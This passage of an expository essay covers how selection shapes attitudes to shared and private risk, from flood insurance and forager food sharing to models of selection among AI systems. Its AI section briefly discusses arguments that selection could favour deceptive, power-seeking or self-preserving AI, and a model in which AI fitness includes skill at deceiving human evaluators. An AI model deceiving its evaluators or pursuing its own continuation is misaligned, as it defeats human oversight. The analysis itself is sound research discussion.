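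The comparison is imperfect because floods are also much rarer than the losses that people insure more readily. Friedl describes a theory that people treat very small probabilities as zero, but finds mixed evidence for it. He also considers whether people buy less insurance because they expect government aid after a disaster. Data from the American flood insurance programme weigh against this explanation, since people bought more insurance where disaster assistance was higher. In his own experiment, the probability of loss was always one half, and people still wanted less insurance against shared losses, which suggests that correlation itself plays some part.

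### Car accidents and plagues

Hanson conjectured that people fear plagues more than car accidents because a plague is a shared risk. The growth model makes it possible to calculate how much more weight selection should give to shared dangers. Compare a rare disaster that kills a certain fraction of everyone with separate accidents that give each person the same overall chance of dying:

| Share of the population the disaster kills | Reduction in long-run growth, relative to separate accidents |
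|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 1.39 times |
| 90% | 2.56 times |
| 97% | 3.6 times |

A disaster lowers long-run growth much more than separate accidents with the same average death toll only if it kills most of the population. Robson and Robalino give the example of an event that happens one year in a hundred and leaves 3 percent of people alive. It adds about 1 percentage point to each person's yearly chance of dying but lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 points. An epidemic that kills one person in a hundred lowers growth by almost exactly as much as car accidents that kill the same number.

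Hanson's conjecture could therefore explain a special horror of events that might kill nearly everyone. It does not explain alarm about wars and epidemics of the usual scale, unless people react to any shared danger as if it might kill nearly everyone. Their failure to insure against floods suggests that they don't. Controlled comparisons would help. For example, researchers could ask people how much they would pay to reduce each of two dangers with the same cause, odds of death and degree of personal control, where one strikes people separately and the other strikes everyone at once.

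### Tracing preferences to ancestors

Robson and Robalino describe a survey by Armin Falk and colleagues that measured attitudes to risk and time among 80,000 people in 76 countries. A related study from 2020 found that populations whose ancestors separated earlier, judging by their genes, differ more in these attitudes. Selection in different ancestral environments would produce this pattern. But groups that separated earlier have also had longer to develop different languages, religions and ways of making a living, which children learn from their parents, so genetic distance tracks cultural differences as well as inherited ones.

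A better test would use the ancestral environment to predict the present attitude. Robson and Robalino propose one for impatience. Since human populations barely grew over most of history, people whose ancestors had high mortality should discount the future more. They ask whether mortality was once low in Sweden, one of the most patient of the long-settled countries in the survey, and high in Egypt, which is impatient, but they do not have the data to answer. The equivalent test for risk would compare how often disasters struck whole regions in the past with how much more the descendants of people who lived there fear shared risks than private ones. The survey measured only a general attitude to risk, without separating shared risks from private ones.

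Robson and Robalino also argue that selection should favour attitudes that adjust to current conditions, because an individual can observe things about its surroundings that its genes could not anticipate. If attitudes do adjust, researchers who find unusual caution in a drought-prone country can't tell from the survey answers whether it comes from the droughts that people's ancestors survived or the ones they have lived through themselves.

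## Food sharing among foragers

The risks hunter-gatherers face are much closer to those of human ancestors than any laboratory gamble is, and sharing food is one of their main protections. A hunter who kills a large animal feeds families whose hunters failed that day, and later eats from other hunters' kills. Anthropologists often describe this as insurance. In the simplest evolutionary models, however, selection is neutral towards idiosyncratic risk, so it isn't obvious why anybody would need insurance against a bad day's hunting.

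### Why separate luck still has a cost

That neutrality applies to the number of offspring, not to food, because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. In Okasha's example, the number of offspring is the square root of the food eaten, so a forager with a certain 5 units averages 2.24 offspring, while one with an even chance of 9 units or 1 averages 2. If eight foragers face this gamble independently and share their food equally, they still average 5 units each, but their average number of offspring rises to 2.21. Pooling recovers about 90 percent of the offspring lost to variation. Over ten generations, a type that pooled in this way would outgrow one that didn't by a factor of about 2.7.

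The harm from a bad outcome also depends on how long a forager has to live with it. Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker (1999) point out in *Risk-sensitive adaptive tactics* that going without water has very different consequences over six hours, six days and six weeks. A family with good fat reserves can even out its lucky and unlucky days without sharing. Sharing helps most when a run of bad luck would outlast those reserves, or when meat would spoil before one family could eat it.

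### The pooling formula

Suppose that n families share equally, that each family's supply of food has the same variance σ², and that the correlation between any two supplies is r. The variance of the total is nσ², plus n(n − 1)rσ² because the supplies vary together. Each family gets 1/n of the total, so dividing by n² gives the variance per family:

σ² × ( r + (1 − r)/n )

Sharing divides the independent part of the variance, (1 − r)σ², by n and leaves the common part, rσ², unchanged. The table gives the standard deviation of each family's food as a percentage of what it would be without sharing.

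| Families sharing | Independent luck (r = 0) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 79% | 94% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | 35% | 59% | 88% |
| 30 | 18% | 52% | 87% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 87% |

Most of the risk reduction from sharing food comes from the first few partners, while each additional family adds opportunities for quarrels and freeloading. This fits the expectation in *The Behavioral Ecology of Food Sharing among North Siberian Foragers* that people who share to reduce risk will do so in fairly small groups of regular cooperators.

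The formula also applies to a single family that spreads its own risks. Winterhalder and colleagues describe a study by Carol Goland of farmers in the Peruvian Andes, who scatter their crops over many small plots. One family needed 3,100 kilograms of potatoes per hectare and got an average of 4,477 from eight fields. If it had planted everything in one of them, it could have harvested from 958 to 11,818 kilograms per hectare. The farmers lost about 7.5 percent of production by scattering their fields, compared with 4 percent if they had put them together.

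### Hunting luck and shares in the field

Hunting large animals is very unreliable. In 1991 Kristen Hawkes and colleagues reported that Hadza hunters in Tanzania failed to kill a large animal on about 97 percent of the days they hunted. At that rate, a lone hunter has a 40 percent chance of killing no large animals in thirty days, while eight hunters with independent luck have less than a 0.1 percent chance. But even those eight have an 18 percent chance of killing none in a week, so a camp also needs plants, honey and small game.

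Gurven's *To give and to give not* (2004) compares sharing in 45 societies of foragers and of people who combine foraging with farming. In all ten groups where researchers had examined the effect of an animal's size, hunters shared more of a large kill than of a small one, and with more families. Robson and Robalino add that people share gathered plants much less than meat. Both patterns fit the idea that sharing is a form of insurance, because luck matters more in hunting than in gathering. But risk may not be the only cause, since a large carcass also holds more meat than one family can use.

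The best-known measurements come from the Ache of Paraguay. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (1985), in *Food Sharing Among Ache Foragers*, found that the Ache shared meat and honey most. Their data, from foraging trips in the early 1980s, showed food divided so equally that the Ache became a symbol of hunter-gatherer generosity. Gurven and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Foragers Share*, caution that these trips are not representative of Ache life, and people keep more for themselves in permanent settlements.

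Gurven's figures allow an estimate of how much insurance such sharing provides. If families are equally productive, have independent luck and all share in the same way, sharing multiplies the variance of a family's food by the sum of the squares of the shares it receives. The last column of the table applies this rule, assuming that the other families get equal portions.

| Group | Share the producing family keeps | Other families that receive food | Standard deviation left |
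|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division among eight, for comparison | 12.5% | 7 | 35% |
| Hiwi and Ache, in settlements | 20% or more | at most 5 | 41% or more |
| Yora, in their village | 40% | 3 | 53% |
| Yuqui, meat only | 69% | about 5 | 70% |

Hiwi and Ache families get most of the possible protection against food shortfalls by sharing with a handful of partners, though dozens of families live nearby. Yuqui hunters get much less protection from sharing. The Yora divide game equally on forest trips but share quite differently elsewhere.

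Sharing also affects which risks a hunter can take. If eight hunters pool independent catches, each can pursue prey with 2.8 times the standard deviation of a lone hunter's catch and still eat as steadily. Hill (1987) suggested that foragers who share as widely as the Ache may need no other protection against going hungry.

A lone hunter can reduce risk by changing which animals he pursues. In 1986 Bruce Winterhalder simulated a forager who encounters six kinds of prey at random, and compared the six diets that would make sense if encounters were perfectly predictable. Bram Tucker later examined the other possible combinations of prey and found several that protected better against a shortfall, so the original simulation understated how much a careful choice of prey can reduce risk. Even so, six hunters who pooled independent catches would cut the standard deviation of each hunter's food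 supply by 59 percent without changing their diet.

### When sharing stops helping

Equal division can kill people when food is very short. Suppose that two households each need 10 units to survive, and that one harvests 12 and the other 4. If they pool everything, each gets 8 and both starve. If the luckier household keeps the 10 it needs and gives away only the rest, it survives. Below the requirement, extra food has increasing returns, so dividing it unevenly can be better for survival. For the same reason, a bird that would starve on a steady diet can do better on a variable one.

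Winterhalder and colleagues report a simulation by Michelle Hegmon of Hopi farmers in the American Southwest, whose maize fields suffered from hail, floods and grasshoppers. Over twenty years, 46 percent of households survived if they never shared, 73 percent if they pooled everything, and 92 percent if they shared only what was left after meeting their own needs.

People seem to share less when food is scarce. Gurven cites accounts of this among the Ik, the Ojibwa and the Northern Shoshone. The Batak of the Philippines share with fewer households in the hungry season before the harvest, and the households they share with live about half as far away as in better times. In an archaeological study of farming settlements in the Mesa Verde region of North America between 901 and 1300, Timothy Kohler and Carla Van West found that people formed larger communities when harvests made cooperation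 worthwhile, and that these communities broke up when withdrawing from exchange became the better choice. This pattern fits the theory, though conflict or migration could also have broken up the communities.

### Drought and distant partners

Sharing food within a band reduces idiosyncratic risk but leaves aggregate risk unchanged, so most of the remaining risk is aggregate. If a drought halves everybody's food, dividing the food equally still leaves everybody with half. In a band of eight families with r = 0.25, aggregate risk makes up 25 percent of the variance before pooling and 73 percent after it.

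Food sharing gives people a reason, unrelated to geometric means, to fear shared losses. If one family's hunt fails, its neighbours can help, but if every hunt fails, nobody nearby can. Foragers could learn this from experience, and so could the volunteers who stacked fewer boxes when a single laser determined everyone's pay. So the box experiment can't show whether their caution came from an inherited dislike of aggregate risk or a learned rule about who can help.

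Partners who live far away can help when the whole band is short of food. Suppose that food supplies have a correlation of 0.25 between families in the same band and are independent between bands. If a band of 8 families pools all its food, the standard deviation of each family's food is 59 percent of what it would be without sharing. Expanding the band to 32 families lowers this to 52 percent, while pooling food across four separate bands of 8 families lowers it to 29 percent.

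The Ju/'hoansi, also known as the !Kung, of Botswana and Namibia had such links. In a system called hxaro, people exchanged beads, clothing, arrows and other gifts with chosen relatives, often after long delays. The gifts showed that a relationship was still active, and partners could ask each other for food or come to stay. Wiessner and Huang (2022) report in *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/‘hoansi Bushman networks* that in 1974 a person had 15 partners on average, who lived between 2 and 200 kilometres away. People spent about 4.4 months a year living with partners, and 69 percent of their possessions were hxaro gifts.

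According to Peaceful Societies, Polly Wiessner's 1982 explanation was that hxaro partners lived far apart because people could not store food and shortages were usually local. They therefore needed partners in places that were unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose the food supply in each of five places fails independently one year in four. A family with partners in all five would find no food anywhere only about once in a thousand years. But if one year in twenty also brings a drought to the whole region, no number of partners within it can lower the risk below 5 percent.

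Hxaro therefore spreads the losses from a disaster that hits a whole band but not the whole region. If a type's members live in many bands with separate droughts, each drought is already idiosyncratic for the type, and the correlation within bands barely reduces the type's long-run growth. Hxaro then helps because of diminishing returns to food, just as sharing between neighbours does. It reduces aggregate risk for a type only if most of that type's members live in one place and their partners elsewhere are of other types.

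Maasai herders in East Africa have a similar institution called osotua, a word that also means umbilical cord. Herders ask an osotua partner for livestock only when they are in need, and only for as much as they need. The partner gives if doing so would not endanger their own herd, and neither keeps accounts. In a 2011 simulation by Athena Aktipis, Lee Cronk and Rolando de Aguiar, herds lasted longer when their owners followed these rules than when they exchanged nothing. The rule about protecting one's own herd works like the restricted sharing that did best in the Hopi simulation.

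Like hxaro, osotua protects partners less when their losses are correlated. Suppose that each of two herds has a 10 percent chance in a given year of falling below the size its owner needs, and that a healthy herd can always rescue a failing one. The chance that both fail in the same year is 1 percent if their failures are independent, 3.25 percent if the correlation between them is 0.25, and 10 percent if the herds always fail together.

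Cash weakened hxaro. Wiessner and Huang compared people's possessions in 1974 with those in 2017 and 2018, and found that people bought more, gave fewer gifts and kept up narrower networks, although they still shared meals. According to a University of Utah account of the research, the system had essentially collapsed. Wiessner and Huang point out that a family loses little by giving away meat it can't eat, and the receiver gains a lot, while money is usually worth as much to the giver as to the receiver. The decline of hxaro therefore fits the idea that people share because of diminishing returns. But the Ju/'hoansi also lost over two thirds of their land in Namibia, settled in permanent villages and began to receive state pensions, and each of these changes could have reduced the need for distant partners.

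### Rival explanations

Sharing can lower risk without having evolved for that purpose. Gurven considers four explanations for sharing and stresses that it reduces variation in food under all of them. An example shows why the explanations are hard to tell apart. If a hunter has 9 units of food and a neighbour has 1, then under the square-root rule, giving away one unit lowers the hunter's offspring by 0.17 and raises the neighbour's by 0.41.

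Under kin selection, people give to relatives who carry copies of the same genes. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours giving if the receiver's benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the giver's loss. Here relatedness must exceed 0.41, as it does for a child (0.5) but not a cousin (0.125). Under reciprocity, selection favours giving if the neighbour has more than a 41 percent chance of returning an equally valuable favour. Under tolerated theft, the hunter gives up the unit because the neighbour would fight harder for it. Under costly signalling, or showing off, selection favours giving the unit away if the display of skill attracts mates or allies worth more than 0.17 offspring.

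The explanations differ in who controls the food and who benefits from it:

| Explanation | Who decides where food goes | Who should get the most | Must the receiver repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | The producer | Close relatives | No |
| Reciprocity | The producer | People who give in return | Yes |
| Tolerated theft | Those who demand it | The hungriest | No |
| Showing off | Anyone | A wide audience | No, others provide the reward |

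Several of Gurven's findings are evidence against tolerated theft as a general explanation. Hadza hunters keep almost twice as much of a large animal as they give to any other family. Among the Dobe !Kung, families often eat small animals by themselves, even though their neighbours would like some. Hunger should also make people demand more, yet they tend to share less widely in hard times. Among the Hiwi and the settled Ache, close relatives receive more than others, even after allowing for how near they live.

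Some evidence supports reciprocity. In eight societies, researchers have measured the correlation between what one family gives another and what it gets back. For all foods together, most of the correlations are statistically significant and range from 0.16 to 0.65. For meat alone, the correlation is 0.46 among the Hadza and 0.34 among the Hiwi, but there is no sign of repayment for the meat the Ache share on forest trips or for turtle meat among the Meriam, who live on islands in the Torres Strait. Gurven considers the correlations too high to be explained by tolerated theft. But neighbours and relatives may often give to each other without either gift depending on the other, which weakens this inference. *Food Transfers Among Hiwi Foragers of Venezuela* (Gurven, Hill and colleagues, 2000) uses path modelling, a statistical method for separating such overlapping influences.

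The lack of repayment on Ache trips may also be misleading. Gurven and colleagues found that people who tend to share at the reservation are more likely to go foraging together, so a family could repay meat from the forest with crops at home. Repayment can also come as help in an emergency. Ache who gave away a larger part of their food were more likely to receive food when ill or injured. This help insures against a rarer and more dangerous risk than an unsuccessful hunt, and a study that weighs meat for a few weeks would miss it.

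The main difficulty for simple reciprocity is explaining why good hunters share. Among the Ache, Hiwi, Pilaga and Yuqui, the best producers consistently give more than they get. Kaplan and Hill had already noted that lasting differences in productivity left Ache reciprocity unbalanced. Someone who expects to give more than they receive gives up a lot of food for insurance. *Showing off*, a study of Ache hunting, suggests that men may gain more by feeding many companions who treat them well in return than by feeding their own families. Gurven reports that Ache women more often named good hunters as lovers, and that successful Meriam hunters had more children than others of their age. But better health could make a man both a better hunter and a more attractive partner, and showing off doesn't explain why women share roots.

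Some food sharing doesn't reduce risk. Hiwi women often give roots to women who already have their own, and nobody ends up with more than she started with. Gurven suggests that these gifts signal a willingness to cooperate. Much of the other sharing evens out predictable differences, because people depend on food from others throughout infancy, childhood and adolescence, as Gurven and Jaeggi point out in *Food Sharing*. The pooling formula covers only sharing that evens out unpredictable differences.

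An insurance arrangement also has to deal with people who stop working because others will feed them. When one group of Gunwinggu families in Australia produced too little, two others agreed to share less with it until it produced more. The Batek of Malaysia, by contrast, tolerated a man who took more than he gave, "because he is a Batek". Gurven argues that because luck plays a large part in hunting, people may judge effort rather than results when they share meat. A hunter who tried and failed would then still be insured.

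Comparisons between societies provide better evidence that sharing works as insurance. *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* (2012) describes an almost universal tendency to exchange foods with a variable supply more than other foods, but notes that this does not prove reciprocity. *The evolution of daily food sharing* (Ringen, Duda and Jaeggi, 2019) compared a worldwide sample of societies, accounting for similarities between related ones. Daily sharing was less common in societies that kept animals, stored food or traded with outsiders, all of which are other ways to get through a shortage. However, storage and trade also make a surplus worth keeping, so tolerated theft would predict less sharing in these societies too.

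Sharing also varies between camps of the same people. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that people who moved to a new camp tended to adopt its level of generosity. Among the Agta of the Philippines, people gave tokens for rice to the least cooperative players in an experimental game, who were often old, pregnant or unable to work. If generosity depends this much on the camp and on other people's needs, differences in sharing are a poor measure of inherited attitudes to risk.

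## Models of selection among AI systems

Growth multiplies across generations, so a bad season reduces a type's growth in the same way whether the type consists of plants or hunters. The same arithmetic would apply to AI systems if some left more copies than others and passed on the features responsible. Developers do copy some systems, build new ones from them and drop the rest. Which attitudes to risk this would favour depends on what developers reward and on how much copies of the same system succeed or fail together.

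### Whether selection applies

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich set out and dispute his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems seem to meet all three, since there are many different systems, some spread more widely than others, and developers build new ones from old ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the systems that work best against their rivals, and he thinks these will tend to be deceptive and to seek power. He expects the change to be quick because software copies itself much faster than animals breed.

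Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions but consider them a bare minimum. Evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take charge of it. Engineers introduce changes on purpose and may redesign a system from scratch. They also borrow from competitors, which mixes lines of descent. Above all, people decide which systems to release and which to retire. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to animal domestication. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish, but they have also made some fighting dogs vicious, so domestication does not guarantee safety.

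Hendrycks would reply that competition takes the choice away from developers. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete hard but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators set standards. They concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft do and that its developers understand its workings less well. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could well favour dominance and self-preservation.

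Their objection is strong against the claim that selection makes AI systems selfish by default, but weaker against the growth arithmetic, because a system that people copy more often becomes more common whatever their reasons for copying it. Human control changes which traits lead people to copy a system. For attitudes to risk, much depends on whether developers see the losses that a risky system can cause. A plane crash is public and expensive for the airline, but a system that risks a rare disaster can look better than its cautious rivals for years before one occurs.

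### Programs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which AI systems design their successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. He starts from the standard theory for organisms. If offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, average fitness rises in every generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. For example, if half the members of a population leave 1 copy each and the other half leave 6 each, average fitness rises from 3.5 to 5.29 in one generation, because descendants of the second half make up six sevenths of the new population.

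Mutation can break this rule. In the standard model, mutation moves many offspring of organisms on a narrow fitness peak onto its slopes, where fitness is lower, so a lower but broader peak can win. If fitness depends on two traits, a peak of height 10 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth factor of 3.8, while a peak of height 6 that is ten times as wide gives 5.4.

Harris thinks AI systems will change much more in each generation than organisms do and will almost never return to an earlier design, so he places the possible programs on a tree where each program leads to the successors it might design. The design probability Qₙₘ is the chance that a successor designed by program m is program n. Nobody controls this probability, because a program's designs follow from its code. The fitness fₙ is the amount of computing power that people allocate to the descendants of program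 n. They might base it on how well the program does its other tasks, or on their own judgment of it.

In each generation, the number of a program's descendants multiplies by their average fitness at the time. After s generations, one copy of the program has

Z(s) = ⟨f(0)⟩ × ⟨f(1)⟩ × … × ⟨f(s − 1)⟩

descendants, where ⟨f(t)⟩ is the average fitness of its descendants after t generations. The lineage exponent is the long-run value of Z(s) to the power 1/s. It is a geometric mean over generations of the arithmetic mean within each generation, much like Robson's criterion, which also averages within a generation before taking logarithms.

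The numbers from the running lottery give very different lineage exponents, depending on how fitness passes down the tree:

| How fitness passes down the tree | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|
| Every program designs successors of which half have fitness 1 and half have fitness 6 | 3.5 |
| All successors have fitness 1 in one generation and 6 in the next, in turn | 2.45 |
| The founder's successors are half 1 and half 6, and each then designs only copies of itself | 6 |

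The last case resembles Heller and Robson's heritable luck, since the lucky half soon makes up nearly the whole lineage.

A program's immediate fitness can predict its lineage exponent poorly. After five generations, a program with fitness 5 whose successors all have fitness 1 has 5 descendants, while a program with fitness 2 whose successors all have fitness 3 has 162.

Harris proves that no descendant can have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. In one of his examples, the first program has fitness 1 and every program designs two successors with equal probability, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The difference is 1/2 in the first generation and halves in each later one. The first program's lineage exponent is 2, a fitness that its best descendants approach but never reach. If its first successor is the worse one,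 with fitness 1/2, no program in that successor's lineage can have fitness above 1. Even if its descendants keep improving, their share of the population falls to zero.

### Takeover and locking

Harris's takeover criterion divides all programs into two groups, such as those with a certain trait and those without it. Each group has its own long-run growth factor, which also counts programs that enter the group because a program outside it designed them. If one group's factor is higher, its share of the population approaches 100 percent. For example, if two groups start at the same size and one multiplies by 3.5 per generation and the other by 3, the slower group makes up about 1 percent of the population after 30 generations.

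The growth factor may never converge. For example, it keeps fluctuating if fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in spells that quickly become longer. Harris therefore requires that the lowest level to which the winner's factor keeps returning be above the highest level to which the loser's factor keeps returning. Equal growth factors do not determine whether one line displaces the other. A line with a constant fitness of 1 and a line whose fitness in generation t is t/(t + 1) both have a lineage exponent of 1, but the second line's share falls to zero.

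None of this guarantees that fitness rises. If each program designs a single, slightly worse successor, fitness falls in every generation, and no better line exists to replace it. Harris adds a condition, η-locking, that rules this out. Every program must have a probability of at least η of designing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and designs only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest level the tree can reach.

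To see why, suppose that this limit is 6 and η is 10 percent. Unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked lines each generation, so their numbers can grow by a factor of at most 5.4. Once any program with a fitness above 5.4 appears, its locked copies eventually outnumber all the unlocked programs. Among locked lines, the fittest grow fastest. Without an upper limit on fitness, however, a new program can have so many offspring that they outnumber all earlier locked copies. Most of these offspring may have low fitness, so low-fitness programs can remain a large share of the population.

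High fitness need not benefit people. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its skill at deceiving its human evaluators, and programs pass on the two traits independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both traits rise to their highest reachable levels. Harris tentatively suggests that allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment would reduce selection for this kind of deception, although programs might still score well without being useful. He also shows that if a single bad program can cause an unlimited loss, the expected benefit can be very bad even when almost every program is close to maximum fitness.

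Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, compete strategically, merge their code or adjust their designs to what other programs do. His positive results depend mainly on the upper limit on fitness and the locking condition. The locking condition is less artificial than it looks, because developers could meet it by always keeping some unmodified copies of each system.

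### What fixed fitness leaves out

The model does not predict any attitude to risk. Each program's fitness is a fixed number, and the population is effectively infinite, so randomness in what a program designs averages out within each generation. No shock affects all copies of a program at once. The alternation between 1 and 6 lowers a lineage's growth as aggregate risk does, but it involves no risk because the sequence is predictable.

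A model of selection can include aggregate risk by making a program's fitness depend on a state that changes at random from one generation to the next. The logarithm of growth is then averaged over the states, which gives Robson's criterion. A state that affects every program equally, such as a chip shortage that halves everyone's computing power, leaves the programs' shares unchanged. Selection depends only on states that the copies of one system share with each other but not with its rivals.

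In the nesting example, animals of one type shared their weather. Copies of an AI system also share flaws, because they usually have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the system behaves. If one copy misjudges a kind of task, the others probably will too. A developer who withdraws a system because of one serious failure withdraws all its copies.

### Copies that win or lose together

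The following calculations extend Robson's criterion to AI copies and are not results from Robson or Harris. Suppose that all copies of a system take the running lottery over 1 or 6. In each generation, there is a probability q that a single draw decides for all of them, and otherwise each copy gets its own draw. The long-run growth rate is

(1 − q) ln 3.5 + q (ln 1 + ln 6)/2

This equals ln 3 when q is about 0.43. Selection favours the lottery over a sure 3 only if the copies share a single draw less often than that.

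In the running lottery with good and bad years, the lottery stayed ahead until the correlation between two members' outcomes reached 0.52. Here the correlation between two copies is q, and the limit is lower. Some members could still draw a 6 in a bad year, but a shared bad draw leaves every copy with 1, and the logarithm penalises this extreme more heavily. Which system will spread therefore depends on both the correlation between copies and whether their outcomes are usually slightly similar or occasionally identical.

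A system can do better still if its copies don't all make the same choice:

| Probability of a shared draw | Growth if all copies take the lottery | Best share of copies in the lottery | Growth at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 100% | 3.50 |
| 0.25 | 3.20 | 80% | 3.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 48% | 3.12 |
| 0.75 | 2.68 | 33% | 3.08 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 25% | 3.06 |

When copies share their luck half the time, a system whose copies all gamble does worse than one that always takes the sure 3, but a system that gambles about half the time beats both. Identical copies can split this way if each uses its own random numbers. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so two copies with the same instructions can act differently.

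Selection acts most strongly against gambles with some chance of total loss. Suppose that in each generation there is a 99 percent chance that every copy leaves 6 successors and a 1 percent chance that a shared failure makes the developer delete the whole line. The arithmetic mean is 5.94, almost twice the sure option's 3, but the geometric mean is zero. The line has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten generations, a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five hundred.

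But developers can store old systems, as a plant stores seeds in the soil. If they keep one saved copy for every hundred running ones and restart from these after a failure, the bad outcome is 0.01 instead of 0. The typical growth factor of the gamble is then 5.63, well above the sure 3. Harris's tree does not allow a return to an earlier program, so it cannot represent this recovery. The loss would be irreversible only if the stored copies also disappeared or nobody were willing to run them again.

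In Harris's model, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so a few programs can account for most of it. If copies share luck, the condition that reliably raises fitness in the model could also leave the population most exposed to a shared failure.

### Few generations, few lineages and a single winner

The geometric mean describes long-run growth, but AI systems may not have gone through enough generations for it to predict which type is ahead. A type that takes the fully shared lottery is ahead of the type with a sure 3 half the time after three generations and 19 percent of the time after five. With the gamble that carries a 1 percent chance of deletion, the risky line is far ahead after ten generations in nine cases out of ten. If a generation is a new model that takes a developer months to build, there have been only a few so far. If programs copied themselves without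 supervision, as Hendrycks imagines, there could be a great many, and a small chance of total loss would matter much more.

Selection also takes time to spread a rare trait, even if chance plays no part. If one type multiplies by 3.5 each generation and its rival by 3, the first needs about 90 generations to go from one in a million to half of the population. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which extends Brennan and Lo's model to AI, proves that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts rare enough. In its model, adaptation is faster when an agent searches among possible improvements and chooses how widely to search. Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems that direct their own development to plan it instead of leaving it to blind selection. Developers can also speed up adaptation, for instance by training a system to avoid risk.

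The number of lineages matters because only independent draws average out. Suppose that four models compete for a fixed amount of computing power, which people divide in proportion to results. Two models take a sure 3, and two take the lottery over 1 or 6, each with its own draw. The gamblers' average share is 49.8 percent, compared with 52.4 percent in the earlier example with five competitors of each kind, so the lottery's higher mean no longer gives them an advantage. Running a million copies of each model changes nothing if all copies of a model get the same draw, because the two gambling models still make only two draws. Having few lineages therefore pushes selection towards some caution about risks that rival models face separately. It also makes the outcome less predictable, since a single bad draw can eliminate the model with the best long-run prospects.

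Keeping only the best performer instead selects for gambling, as winner-take-all contests do among animals. Suppose that a developer tests one system that always scores 3 and ten that score 1 or 4 with equal chance. The gamblers average only 2.5, but with a single test each, at least one of them beats the steady system 99.9 percent of the time. Its successors average only 2.5, because it won by luck. If each system's score is its average over 25 independent tests, a given gambler beats the steady system only about 5 percent of the time, but at least one of the ten still does so more than 40 percent of the time. More tests would reduce this further, but not if they all depend on the same hidden weakness, since the results would then be right or wrong together.

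### Selection by wealth

If AI systems traded with their own funds, selection could act on their wealth instead of their number of copies. A trader that reinvests profits controls a growing share of the market, and one that keeps losing money disappears, so no developer has to choose between them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews research on this process, including Blume and Easley's 1992 result. It does not discuss AI systems, but its models cover any trader that follows a fixed rule.

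In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, each asset pays out in only one possible state of the world. A trader's rule sets what fraction of wealth to save and how to divide those savings between the assets. The odds depend on prices, which depend on how everybody else invests, whereas Kelly's gambler faced fixed odds. The market selects for the highest expected growth rate of a trader's share of total wealth. If one trader's rule always gives the highest expected growth rate, that trader ends up with all the wealth. A trader does at least as well as any other by saving at the highest rate in the market and dividing these savings in proportion to the true probabilities of the states. Someone with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience would do this.

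For example, suppose that one state occurs with probability 0.75, and that two traders save at the same rate. One puts 75 percent of their savings on that state and the other puts 90 percent. The bolder trader gains on the other each time the likelier state occurs, but loses much more ground each time it doesn't. If they start with equal wealth, the trader who matched the probabilities typically has about a hundred times as much as the other after 50 rounds. But the bolder trader would win in the long run if they saved 95 percent of their wealth each round and the matching trader saved only 85 percent.

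Traders can be rational and still lose everything to others who are not, if their attitude to risk or their spending makes their wealth grow too slowly. In a related result that Blume and Easley mention, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that its reserves stay limited, and a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it.

A later result limits the case for logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley report that attitudes to risk have no effect on which traders survive if markets are complete, meaning that traders can insure against every event, and if the economy's total output stays within fixed limits. Survival depends instead on patience and the accuracy of traders' beliefs. Two equally patient traders with correct beliefs trade until the ratio between the values they place on an extra unit of consumption is the same in every state. Because total output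 is limited, neither trader's consumption can then shrink to nothing. The more cautious trader survives by adjusting both savings and investments, which the fixed rules of the earlier model do not allow.

If markets are incomplete, even traders with accurate beliefs may not survive. Overoptimistic traders can drive the price of an asset so high that better-informed traders prefer to spend their money now and save too little.

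These results imply that selection among AI traders depends as much on the rules for withdrawing and adding money as on the traders' attitudes to risk. An owner who withdraws profits every month lowers the system's savings rate, and an owner who tops up its account after each loss protects it from selection. The logarithmic rule has an advantage mainly if systems reinvest a fixed share of their wealth and nobody replaces their losses. Few AI systems would meet these conditions without their owners' consent.

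### Many copies and one decision

The models above describe which systems become common. A separate argument concerns how an agent with many copies should choose, whether or not selection acts on it. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) applies this argument to people who want to do good. It starts from evidential decision theory, which compares options by how good the world is likely to be given that one chooses them. On this view, a person's choice is evidence about what similar people elsewhere choose. There may be a vast number of such people, so choosing a risky way to help is evidence that many others are taking similar risks. If the outcomes of those risks are independent, the total result is almost certain to be close to its expected value, so a risk-averse person should pick the option with the higher expected value.

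Suppose one option saves one life for certain, and another saves either three lives or none, with equal chances. If a cautious person values outcomes at the square root of the total number of lives saved, the sure option is worth 1 and the gamble 0.87. If two people make the same choice and their outcomes are independent, the sure option is worth 1.41 and the gamble 1.48, so the gamble is better. With a hundred people, the values are 10 and 12.2.

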